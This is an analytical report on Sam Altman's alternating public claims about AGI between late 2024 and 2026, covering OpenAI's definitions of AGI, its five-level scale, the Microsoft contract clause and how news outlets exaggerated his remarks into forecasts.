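# Sam Altman's Alternating Claims About AGI, 2024–2025, and Their Value as Forecasts

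## What OpenAI means by AGI, and what makes a statement a forecast

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He and a small group of researchers announced the company in December 2015 and started work a few weeks later, as he recalled in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). He still ran it at the start of December 2026, when Moore's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) covered his appearance at an Amazon Web Services conference. From the beginning, OpenAI's declared aim has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

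Between November 2024 and August 2025, Altman several times spoke as if AGI were close and then told people to expect less. He made more claims up to the summer of 2026. Few people know more than he does about how OpenAI's research is going, but his company also depends on investors and customers who believe in that research. To judge how much his statements are worth as predictions, we need to know what he means by AGI and what a prediction must contain before it can turn out wrong.

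Altman made these statements in many different settings. Some come from a long interview with Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, recorded in a machine-made transcript of Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024). Others come from his personal blog, which Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed* searched for hints of the company's plans and TIME discussed alongside his other remarks that winter. Fortune (2025) reported on a social media post, Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025) on a television interview, and Windows Central on a podcast. The latest statements include remarks in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

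| Date | What Altman said | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Names AGI when asked what excites him about 2025 | Interview, Y Combinator |
| December 2024 | AGI will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" | Remark quoted by TIME |
| 5 January 2025 | OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI | Blog post "Reflections", quoted by TIME |
| 5 January 2025 | AGI will "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's term | Bloomberg interview, quoted by TIME |
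| 20 January 2025 | People should cut their expectations "100x" | Post reported by Fortune |
| Early August 2025 | AGI is "not a super useful term" | CNBC interview, in Newsio |
| Mid-August 2025 | Warns of an AI bubble | Dinner with reporters |
| Late 2025 | AGI may already have "whooshed by" | Podcast, in Windows Central |
| July 2026 | The singularity (runaway AI progress) has arrived | Remarks reported by ABC News |
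| By August 2026 | Expects AGI by the end of 2026 | Public remarks |

### The charter definition

OpenAI's charter, a page of principles it published in April 2018, formally defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The phrase "highly autonomous" rules out some systems, such as a chatbot that needs a person at every step, but most of the other words are vague.

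Whether software qualifies as AGI depends on what "economically valuable work" covers. If the phrase includes plumbing and nursing, software cannot qualify without a capable robot body. According to TIME, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave the difficulties of robotics as one reason to doubt confident claims about AGI. If the phrase means only desk work, the standard is much easier to meet.

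"Most" has the same problem. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work and a system outperforms people at six of them. The system meets the definition if we count kinds of work, but not if we count wages and those six earn only 40% of the total. The result could also change if OpenAI's definition included cost, because an employer would hand over only four of the six if the system cost more than a worker at the other two. It is also unclear whether the system has to outperform the average worker or the best specialist.

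For years, money depended on who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and that OpenAI's own board would determine when the company had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board would make. In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in all, though TIME noted that the declaration was still within the board's "reasonable discretion". In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Six months later the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would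 be, in OpenAI's words, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took this to be the end of the whole arrangement.

That left no one appointed to judge a claim of AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked if this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

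OpenAI has also used wordings other than the charter's. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* applies the term to AI systems "generally smarter than humans", without reference to work. In February 2025 Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" in his essay *Three Observations* and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. This version replaces the charter's "outperform" with "at human level" and "most" with "many", and it drops both autonomy and economic value. A system could therefore meet the essay's standard years before it met the charter's. Altman added a footnote saying that he was not changing the definitions that governed the deal with Microsoft, so at that point OpenAI's public description of AGI differed from its contractual one. More than a year later, Altman (2026) kept AGI in the company's mission in *Our principles*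 but did not define it.

Public opinion about what counts as AGI has also shifted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, Altman said before GPT-5 existed that many people would have taken systems like GPT-4 for AGI ten years earlier, but now saw "a nice little chatbot". He welcomed the shift because it made his staff work harder, but it also makes it harder to hold a prediction to its original meaning.

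### The five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a different way to describe progress, a five-level scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the levels from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced. In order, they are chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid in invention; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

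In the Y Combinator interview, Altman said OpenAI made the scale because AGI had become a "badly overloaded word" that people used to mean all kinds of things. The scale was the company's best guess at the order in which abilities would arrive. He thought OpenAI had reached level two earlier in 2024 with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. He described agents as systems that do longer tasks and ask people for help when they need it, and he expected them sooner than most people did. He compared an innovator to a scientist who investigates a poorly understood phenomenon over a long period. He admitted that level five was "slightly amorphous".

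Two months later he told Bloomberg that some people would call each of the five levels AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported that he hoped the levels would give a more specific idea of progress than a yes-or-no answer.

The levels help a little, since a listener learns more from "We are at level two" than from "we are close to AGI". But OpenAI's short descriptions don't specify what a system must do to reach each level. An agent that books a restaurant table and an agent that runs a software project for a week both take actions, and a reader can't tell from the descriptions which of them reaches level three, or how often it has to succeed. The levels also overlap. Tan told Altman about a team at a recent programming contest that had used o1 with design software to turn an airfoil that would not fly into one with competitive lift, and said it sounded like level four. Altman replied that he had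 expected the step from agents to innovators to be much harder and to need new ideas, but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him current models could already produce a great deal of innovation. So a model that OpenAI placed at level two was arguably doing some level-four work before OpenAI had reached level three.

The scale also can't be used to determine when AGI has arrived. Goldman noticed immediately that the term doesn't appear on it. AGI might be level five or level four, or OpenAI might announce it at some other point. She contrasted the scale with one from Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, which grades how well a system performs, from "emerging" through "competent" and "expert" to "superhuman". Those grades at least make it possible to compare a system with people of known skill.

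### Superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in a 2014 book, and by his definition, which TIME quotes, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The charter requires only that AI outperform people at most work, so a system could be AGI and still do worse than the best mathematicians or novelists.

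Altman treats AGI and superintelligence as stages of one continuous development. In December 2024 he spoke of "a long continuation" from the first to the second, with the world going on in mostly the same way after AGI. He put AGI within Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, but had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days is a little over eight years, and five thousand is nearly fourteen. In the Y Combinator interview he called this timeline "our hope, our guess" and allowed that progress could hit an unexpected wall. Anyone who applies his date for AGI to superintelligence, or the reverse, can be wrong by a decade.

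### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast, in the strict sense, has four parts: an event, a deadline, a probability, and a resolution rule, which is an agreed way to tell whether the event happened. Most talk about AGI lacks at least one of these parts.

OpenAI's charter comes close to the form of a forecast. The company promises to stop competing with another project, and to help it instead, if that project is safety-conscious and nears AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." This gives an event (building AGI), a date (within two years) and a probability (above 50%), but no rule for deciding whether the event has happened. A survey that TIME cites also lacks only this rule. In it, more than 2,700 AI researchers together gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform people on most tasks by 2027, provided science continued without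 interruption. Altman's remark about Trump's term has an event and a date, but its only indication of probability is the word "probably." His claim that AGI will come sooner than most people think has no date, and checking it would require knowing when most people expect AGI.

The statement "AGI is coming soon" cannot be proved false, because "soon" sets no deadline and the speaker can always set a higher standard for AGI. A longer, clumsier forecast could turn out false. For example, someone could have said in January 2025 that there was a 70% chance that by 31 December 2026 a single AI system, working alone, would beat experienced professionals at more than half of 200 paid desk tasks. The tasks would represent each kind of desk work in proportion to the wages paid for it, the system could cost no more than the professionals, and a panel with no ties to OpenAI would mark the results and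 publish them.

Each choice in this forecast can change the answer. If the 200 tasks include manual trades, the system automatically fails many of them. Without the limit on cost, a slow and expensive system can pass. A deadline one year earlier would exclude everything released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. Raising the probability from 70% to 95% doesn't change the event being forecast, but it makes a miss count far more against the forecaster. A single miss doesn't strictly refute either figure, so scoring requires a series of forecasts.

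The rule of resolution matters at least as much, and here OpenAI's own history supplies the candidates. One more comes from ARC-AGI, a test meant to reward reasoning over recall. Altman told Bloomberg that its makers would count 85% as a pass and that OpenAI's system had scored 87.5%. Keep the event as "OpenAI has AGI" and the deadline as the end of 2026, and change only the rule:

| Rule of resolution | Answer in early December 2026 |
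|---|---|
| A model scores 85% on ARC-AGI | Yes, by January 2025 |
| OpenAI's president says he believes it | Yes, in September 2026 |
| OpenAI has earned its investors $100 billion in profit | No, on its own projections: in January 2025 it reportedly expected no profit before 2029 |
| An independent panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | None possible under the old contract: the companies dropped the clause in April 2026 |

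The ARC-AGI row also shows that a precise rule is not enough. Anyone can check a score of 87.5%, but Altman called the test "a North Star toward AGI", and a system can make progress towards AGI without reaching it. PYMNTS nonetheless ran the story under a headline about passing the "AGI threshold".

### Capability, economic effect and market value

Altman has made claims about what AI can do, how it affects the economy, and what AI companies are worth. These are separate matters, and even a well-made forecast about one can mislead if people take it for a forecast about another.

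In "Three Observations", Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If ten times the spending buys one step of improvement, the next step takes ten times as much again. This is a claim about capability, and a rough one, since intelligence has no agreed unit. He also wrote that the value to society of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, which is a claim about economic effect and much harder to test. Yet in the same essay he expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024. These claims are compatible because even a very good system takes time to change output, as firms have to buy it, trust it and rearrange work around it. His prediction in "Reflections" that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce therefore needs separate checks on whether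 agents began doing such work and whether companies' output changed materially.

Market value is the price investors put on a company's future profits, so it depends on who keeps the gains. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. At the start of that year, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars annually. An AI bubble exists if prices like this are higher than later earnings will justify, which can happen even if the technology works as promised. Altman's own essay suggests why. He estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and he compared AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread through the economy while hardly anyone thinks about transistor companies. Someone who believes this can warn of a bubble without retracting any claim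 about AGI.

The $100 billion test in the Microsoft agreement conflated the three, since it judged a machine's abilities by how much its owner could earn. A company with a mediocre system might have passed if its sales force was excellent, and one that built AGI but gave it away would have failed.

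## November and December 2024: AGI named among the hopes for 2025

Y Combinator released its 47-minute video interview with Altman on 8 November 2024. Altman, who once ran Y Combinator, had started the interview series eight years before Garry Tan revived it with Altman as the guest. The conversation is friendly and aimed at people who want to found companies. Much of it is about how Altman recruited OpenAI's first researchers and why start-ups have an edge when technology moves fast. Altman said he loved Y Combinator for encouraging slightly implausible optimism about technology.

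Near the end, Tan asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. Altman answered AGI, then added "Yeah" and "Excited for that." He then repeated the question to himself and said he was more excited about having a child than he had ever been about anything.

Three machine-made transcripts of the Y Combinator interview have the same words about AGI but differ slightly around them. In one, Altman is looking forward to "Probably a kid"; the other two have "Growing a kid", which he is unlikely to have said. The subtitles on VoiceTube, a site for learning English from videos, render Nick Bostrom's surname as "Both strung me up" and put a question mark after "AGI". None of the three transcripts labels its speakers, so from the text alone, Tan could have suggested AGI and Altman agreed. The news site Futurism attributed the word to Altman and described him as answering "immediately".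 Only the recording can show who said it, but if Tan did, the answer is even weaker as a prediction.

### A prediction, or something to look forward to

Altman may have meant that AGI would arrive in 2025, or only that he looked forward to working on it that year.

Tan's wording supports reading Altman's answer as a prediction. Tan asked "What's to come?", a question about events, and Altman's other answer, the child, was an event he expected in 2025. Altman had also sounded confident earlier in the interview. He said this was the first time he had felt that OpenAI knew what to do, and he called its research path "fairly clear". He thought the world had not yet noticed what was happening and that progress would be much faster than people realized.

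But Altman was more careful when he discussed building AGI directly. In the Y Combinator interview he said it "will still take a huge amount of work", that there were "some known unknowns", and that it would be hard and take a while. The end of 2025 was less than fourteen months away. "A while" could mean a year, but it would be an odd phrase for someone who expected to reach by then a goal his company had pursued for almost nine years. When Tan asked about his estimate that superintelligence might be "thousands of days" away, Altman talked about progress compounding for three, six or nine more years. He also recalled that OpenAI had started with assumptions about how AGI would go and had been "badly wrong" many times.

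OpenAI's five-level scale is also evidence that Altman was not predicting AGI for 2025, but only if AGI means level five. He put the company at level two, so it would have had to climb three levels in little more than a year. However, he said recent demonstrations had made him more hopeful about level four, and the scale does not require AGI to be placed at level five.

His advice to founders is harder to use as evidence of when he expected AGI. He told them that the laws of business still applied and that they needed to build something of enduring value. This seems strange advice from someone who expects machines to outperform people at most paid work within a year, unless he also expects AGI to change society little. Altman had predicted this only days earlier, telling Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast *20VC*, that in five years people would say the AGI moment "came and went", while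 society would have changed "surprisingly little". The remark also suggests a looser timetable than 2025, since AGI could arrive in 2028 and still have come and gone by late 2029.

Altman also used "AGI" as a name for OpenAI's whole project, so for him being excited about AGI was close to being excited about work. He told Tan that the company had said from the beginning that it was going after AGI, when this sounded "impossibly crazy", and that saying so had attracted talented young researchers.

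The interview fairly strongly favours the looser meaning. Altman had just described a long and difficult job with open questions, so he probably wasn't announcing its completion date in three or four words. But the transcript can't show that he thought AGI in 2025 was out of reach, and with a low enough bar it might not have been. A month later, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath reported that The Verge, the technology site he wrote for, had heard that OpenAI planned to combine its language models and declare the result AGI. If Altman had something like that in mind, he could have regarded 2025 as realistic without expecting a machine that could do most people's jobs.

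### How the answer became "AGI in 2025"

On the day of the release, the X account Tsarathustra posted the exchange with the caption that Altman "says AGI is coming in 2025" and was also expecting a child. The caption presented his excitement as a statement of fact and left out everything he had said about unknowns and hard work.

Al-Sibai embedded that post in her Futurism article, *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He's Excited About Next Year*. She first described Altman as "almost flippant" in suggesting that AGI would come within the next calendar year, which fits the tone of the exchange. A few paragraphs later, she called the same words a "proclamation about AGI's imminent arrival in 2025". Her headline presented AGI as the main thing he was excited about, although she quoted him saying he was most excited about the child.

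By 12 November, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide had run the story under the headline *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025*. The text beneath it reported only that Altman claimed AGI "could be achieved" in 2025. A reader on the site's forum compared the two that day and complained of clickbait. According to the article, Altman also declared AGI to be simply an engineering problem and called the path "basically clear". Neither phrase is in the transcripts. He said that OpenAI "basically" knew what to do and, separately, that its research path was "fairly clear", so "basically clear" looks like a blend of the two.

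Tom's Guide placed AGI at level five, the top of OpenAI's scale. Altman had put no date on level five, so the headline attributed to him a much larger claim than he had made. The same article gave a reason for doubt, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a then new benchmark of hard mathematics.

Two weeks later, Robb (2024) omitted the hedge entirely. In *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*, published by the business technology site eWeek on 25 November, Robb wrote that Altman "believes" AI will at least equal human intelligence "within a year", which put the deadline about five weeks before the end of 2025. In early December, Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* called Altman "seemingly certain" of reaching AGI in 2025, then reported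 in the next paragraph that he had "vaguely indicated" it could happen. Techopedia later treated "AGI could debut as early as 2025" as his prediction and asked experts whether he was right.

The reporters had some basis for what they wrote, since Altman named AGI when Tan asked him about 2025. He also knew that people would pay attention to the word. But the year came from Tan's question, and people who retold the exchange added the certainty. Robb's version is a better forecast than Altman's words because it has an event and a deadline that a reader could check.

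### The DealBook Summit

Altman spoke about AGI again on 4 December 2024, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him before a live audience at The New York Times' annual DealBook Summit, held at Jazz at Lincoln Center in New York. The newspaper's episode notes for *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) describe AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do, a far higher bar than the one in OpenAI's charter. Altman's claim would therefore have sounded much bolder to listeners who had the newspaper's definition in mind than to those who knew the charter's.

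The year 2025 came up early in the conversation, in connection with agents. Video Highlight's machine-generated summary, *The Next Frontier*, places Altman's optimism about 2025 alongside a discussion of systems that could handle complex tasks as a very capable person would. Windows Central reported that he expected people to look at the systems of 2025 and say, "Wow, I did not expect that." Altman made his remark about AGI much later and gave no year.

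Sorkin had by then moved on to Microsoft, whose $13 billion deal with OpenAI was reportedly in danger. Altman answered, "I don't think we're disentangling", according to Keegan's *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches*. He admitted to some "misalignments or challenges". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* quotes him conceding that there is "not no tension" but calling the two companies' incentives "pretty aligned". They then discussed what would happen to the deal if OpenAI reached AGI.

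Altman replied that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as a marker along the way. He said the company had left itself "some flexibility" because it didn't know what would happen. He guessed that AGI would come earlier than people generally expect and would "matter much less". He said many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised would not come at the moment of AGI. The world would carry on in mostly the same way, with a faster economy, and a long stretch of development would follow before superintelligence. Heath also reports that Altman expected economic disruption to take a little longer than people think because of "a lot of inertia in society", with perhaps not much change in the first couple of years and then perhaps a lot.

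The context affects what "hit AGI" means here, because Altman was answering a question about a contract under which OpenAI's own board would decide when AGI existed. "Flexibility" may well refer to that decision. If so, he was partly guessing about something OpenAI could bring about by a vote.

Windows Central misquoted the key sentence as saying that AGI "won't matter much less", which is roughly the opposite of what Altman said. This was presumably a slip, since the rest of the article describes a small impact on society, but anyone who copied only the quotation would have mistaken Altman's deflating claim for a bold one.

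### Sooner, and less important

Altman predicts that AGI will arrive sooner than people expect and do less than they expect. One way to make both predictions true is to lower the standard for what counts as AGI. If we required a system to beat people at 60% of desk tasks instead of 95%, we would expect AGI sooner and expect it to affect the economy less, without having changed our view of the technology.

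In early 2023 OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity", and Heath thought the company's leaders now used "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. He noted that this was convenient, since OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on AGI and not on superintelligence.

Altman's own explanation was inertia. It doesn't require an easier definition of AGI, because even a system that met the charter's standard would spread slowly through the economy. This is a reasonable explanation for slow economic change, but Heath's account better explains why the dangers would also be delayed. Beebom noted that OpenAI's 2023 essay on planning for AGI had warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". A criminal could misuse a powerful system before employers adopted it. If AGI brings few of these dangers when it arrives, either OpenAI has found ways to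 prevent them or the system it calls AGI is weaker than the one it warned about.

Beebom called the remark a flip-flop, which is fair compared with the warnings of 2023 but not with what Altman had said a month earlier. On a *20VC* episode released on 4 November, he had already predicted that AGI would pass and society would change surprisingly little. In an exchange with Tan released later that week, he named AGI among his hopes for 2025. That exchange made the headlines rather than the podcast, probably because it was short and included a year.

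According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, Altman said at the end of the DealBook interview that AGI excited him but that becoming a parent meant more. He had also mentioned AGI and parenthood together in his November answer to Tan, but this time no one took the remark for a prediction. The summary is weak evidence, but it suggests that the November answer was something he often said about his life that winter.

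Journalists drew opposite headlines from the same interview. Heath wrote that Altman was lowering the bar, while Windows Central reported that AGI would come sooner than anticipated. In the entertainment trade paper Variety, Spangler's (2024) *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Arrival of AI ‘Superintelligence’* led with the claim that this arrival would be "more intense than people think". Spangler did report that the effect would be minimal at first, but he treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and so left out the long interval that Altman had put between them. An aggregator's summary of Variety's *OpenAI CEO Altman* (2024) then had him predicting the first instances of AGI by 2025. This again tied AGI to 2025, though in the interview Altman seems to have used that year for agents. At CNN, Morrow, in *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not*, was unimpressed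 by either half of the message. She called Altman the P.T. Barnum of the AI industry and summarized his reassurance as "the nerds are on it".

### The two remarks as forecasts

Neither remark has all four parts of a forecast.

| Remark | Event | Deadline | Probability | Resolution rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Tan, if a prediction | AGI, undefined | End of 2025, from Tan's question | None | None |
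| To Tan, if a hope | None | None | None | None |
| To Sorkin: AGI will come sooner | AGI, undefined | Before most people expect it | "My guess" | None, except the board's decision under the Microsoft contract |
| To Sorkin: AGI will matter less | A smaller effect than people expect | The "first couple of years" after AGI | "Maybe" | None |

Even if Altman meant his answer to Tan as a prediction, he didn't make clear what event he was predicting. He had called the term "AGI" overloaded in the same interview, and he didn't say which meaning he was excited about. Anyone who scores him on whether AGI arrived in 2025 has to choose a definition for him and assume that he was predicting it for that year.

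The remark to Sorkin looks more careful, because Altman called it a guess, but it is harder to test. Most people in the world have never named a date for AGI. If the typical person expected it in 2040, AGI could arrive as late as 2039 and Altman would still be right. Comparing him with the heads of AI laboratories would give him far fewer years in which to be right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was predicting 2026 or 2027, according to Tom's Guide, while Techopedia counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who thought AGI might be a decade or more away. Altman's remark could therefore mean AGI by 2025 or by the mid-2030s, depending on whom he was comparing himself with.

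His claim about the effects of AGI has a loose time limit, the first couple of years after AGI arrives, but without an agreed way to tell when that happens, nobody knows when to start counting. The wording also allows for almost any result, since little may change at first and a lot may change later. Only an immediate upheaval would clearly count against him, and even then he could point to the "maybe".

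## January 2025: from "we know how to build AGI" to "cut your expectations 100x"

On Saturday 4 January 2025, in his first X post of the year, Altman shared what he called a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side". A few minutes later he explained that he intended two meanings. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025), one was the simulation hypothesis, that we live in a computer simulation. The other was that nobody can know when the critical moment in AI's "takeoff", its period of runaway improvement, happens. He added that he liked that the story also worked in many other ways.

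The explanation makes the story a slightly weaker claim. If nobody can identify the critical moment, Altman couldn't either, so he wasn't announcing that it had passed. He still put the world near it. The story can't fail as a prediction, because "unclear which side" allows for a singularity in the past or the future.

### The essay and the interview

The next day Altman published an essay on his blog and Bloomberg published a long interview with him. He ended the essay by thanking his interviewer, Josh Tyrangiel, for "sort of prompting this".

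*Reflections* (Altman, 2025) is mostly about OpenAI's past, including the launch of ChatGPT, its growth from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million, and the board's firing of Altman in November 2023. Only three paragraphs near the end are about the future. In them, Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that agents might start to do paid work that year. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word", and that he was "pretty confident" everyone would see what OpenAI saw within a few years.

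This is bolder than what he had told Garry Tan two months earlier, when he spoke of known unknowns and a huge amount of work. But other parts of the essay were more cautious, so anyone who read all of it had reason to be less certain than someone who saw only the sentence about AGI. Near the top, Altman wrote that there was "still so much we don't know" and that it was "still so early". Further down, he wrote that he expected more twists and turns.

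That sentence has no deadline. It would turn out false if OpenAI tried its method and failed, but outsiders didn't know what the method was or how long OpenAI expected it to take. "As we have traditionally understood it" presumably refers to the charter's standard, and TIME read it that way, although Altman didn't say so.

In the Bloomberg interview, he said AGI would "probably" arrive during Trump's term and called AGI "a very sloppy term". Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quoted him as saying that many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee and it turned out to be a great software engineer. He had no "deep, precise answers" about how autonomous AGI must be, or whether it must match the best people in a field or only the 98th percentile.

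Over one weekend, Altman was confident that he knew how to build AGI but unsure what counted as AGI. Those positions can be compatible, because a company could know how to keep making its systems more capable without knowing when other people would start to call them AGI. Even so, a date for AGI is harder to defend, because the AI software engineer might arrive years before a system that meets the charter's standard. A listener couldn't tell which of the two he was promising by January 2029.

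Altman also admitted in the interview that he had once made up a "totally random" date for AGI: 2025, ten years after OpenAI's founding. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, discussed the admission in an 8 January column, republished by NDTV as *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025). She found his candour refreshing until he "breezily" made another prediction in the same interview. In her view, such admissions made his other claims sound more credible than they were, and he had become "a master of modulating between humility and hype". Her complaint that he alternated came twelve days before his post about cutting expectations, which is now the best-known example.

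Olson had a fair point about Altman's record, since he himself said that an earlier date had no basis. But her column also turned his statement that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 into a claim that they would.

### Passing the "AGI threshold"

News sites made Altman's claims sound even stronger. PYMNTS, which covers payments and technology, headlined its account of the interview "Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold". Altman had only cited the system's passing score on ARC-AGI, one test of reasoning with "AGI" in its name, but the colon makes the headline look like something he said.

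Only readers who got past the headline had good reason to doubt that Altman had just announced AGI, because the first sentence under it reports that he thinks "AGI" has become a very sloppy term. PYMNTS also reported that OpenAI planned to introduce the model on 10 January. The model was o3, which OpenAI had demonstrated in December. The public first got to use a version of it, the smaller o3-mini, on 31 January.

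Keegan made a smaller change of the same kind by dropping the "probably", so that under his headline AGI "will arrive during Trump's time". Fortune attributed to the January essay a remark that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Altman had written that earlier, as TIME correctly reported, and the January essay contains neither the phrase nor any timetable for superintelligence.

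### How the rumour grew

Some of the excitement that month had a solid basis. In its December demonstration, o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Then, in January, a contractor for Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, complained that OpenAI had paid for it without the contributing mathematicians knowing. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch kept back a set OpenAI hadn't seen. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AGI, accused OpenAI of arranging the demonstration to look closer to AGI than it was. None of this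 proves that the score was inflated, but outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for part of the evidence behind its confidence.

OpenAI's staff also gave hints. One researcher, Stephen McAleer, posted that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

By 16 January, readers were sharing a comment by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with a large following among people who work on AI. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted its main technical argument that day. Branwen argued that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 reaches the right answer after many wrong turns, OpenAI can delete the wrong turns and train the next model on the clean solution. That model can then solve harder problems, which yield better data. If this loop kept working, progress could be much faster than the products on sale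 suggested.

Branwen used the loop to explain why OpenAI's people seemed "almost euphorically, optimistic" on Twitter. He suggested they might believe they had "broken out" and that a model two or three generations on could automate AI research. He based this partly on Altman's own language, comparing the November remark about progress compounding for three, six or nine years with the new claim to know how to build AGI, and saw growing confidence. As the comment spread, Branwen, who was trying to work out what OpenAI's staff believed, added a note that he did not think the company had achieved AGI or was about to.

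Many readers missed the distinction. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* that Altman's comment fuelled rumours that OpenAI had already made the breakthrough in secret. Anonymous X accounts that claimed inside knowledge without proof went further and announced that the company had superintelligence.

On Friday 17 January, Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, wrote that there was "lots of vague AI hype on social media these days" and that, although there were good reasons for optimism, "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". He thought o1 had opened a new way to improve models, by giving them longer to think, but that OpenAI was still early in using it and had not achieved superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), which first covered Brown's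 post on 19 January, presented it as a direct challenge to statements from inside OpenAI such as McAleer's.

Also on 19 January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published the most respectable version of the rumour. It reported that insiders expected a leading company, "possibly OpenAI", to announce a breakthrough within weeks that unleashed "Ph.D.-level super-agents". Several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress, and Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for government officials in Washington on 30 January. Axios also quoted Brown and warned that the AI world was full of hype, that investors had reason to exaggerate small advances, and that models still made things up.

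The briefing was less secret than it sounded. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), a policy document published six days earlier, had announced that Altman would hold a gathering in Washington on 30 January "to preview the state of AI advancement". The event looked like evidence that something extraordinary was coming because it was reported alongside claims from anonymous sources and accounts of spooked employees.

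Cyber Daily's *Altman says ‘pls chill’, asks fans to lower AGI expectations* soon merged the separate stories. It credited Branwen with the sentence about jazzed and spooked staff and joined it to his remarks on o3 as a single quotation. Branwen had mentioned that sentence only to say, in a later addition to his comment, that he had not been relying on it.

### The post of 20 January, clause by clause

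Altman replied on 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration. He complained that "Twitter hype" had got out of hand again. OpenAI would not release AGI "next month", he wrote, "nor have we built it." He told followers that OpenAI had "some very cool stuff" for them but asked them to "pls chill and cut your expectations 100x!"

The "next month" in the first denial was February 2025. OpenAI released several products by the end of that month and called none of them AGI. The denial required little forecasting skill, because Altman decides what OpenAI releases and was describing his own plans for a single month.

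"Nor have we built it" is a statement about the present, not a forecast. Altman was in a position to know whether it was true, but outsiders could test it only indirectly, from what OpenAI released next. Its truth also depends on what he meant by AGI, since he had told Bloomberg two weeks earlier that some people would apply the term to any of OpenAI's five levels. ChatGPT was already AGI by the loosest of those standards, so he must have had a stricter one in mind. The products OpenAI released over the next six weeks support his statement on any strict standard.

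Readers can check whether OpenAI released new products after Altman promised "very cool stuff," but whether those products are cool is a matter of taste.

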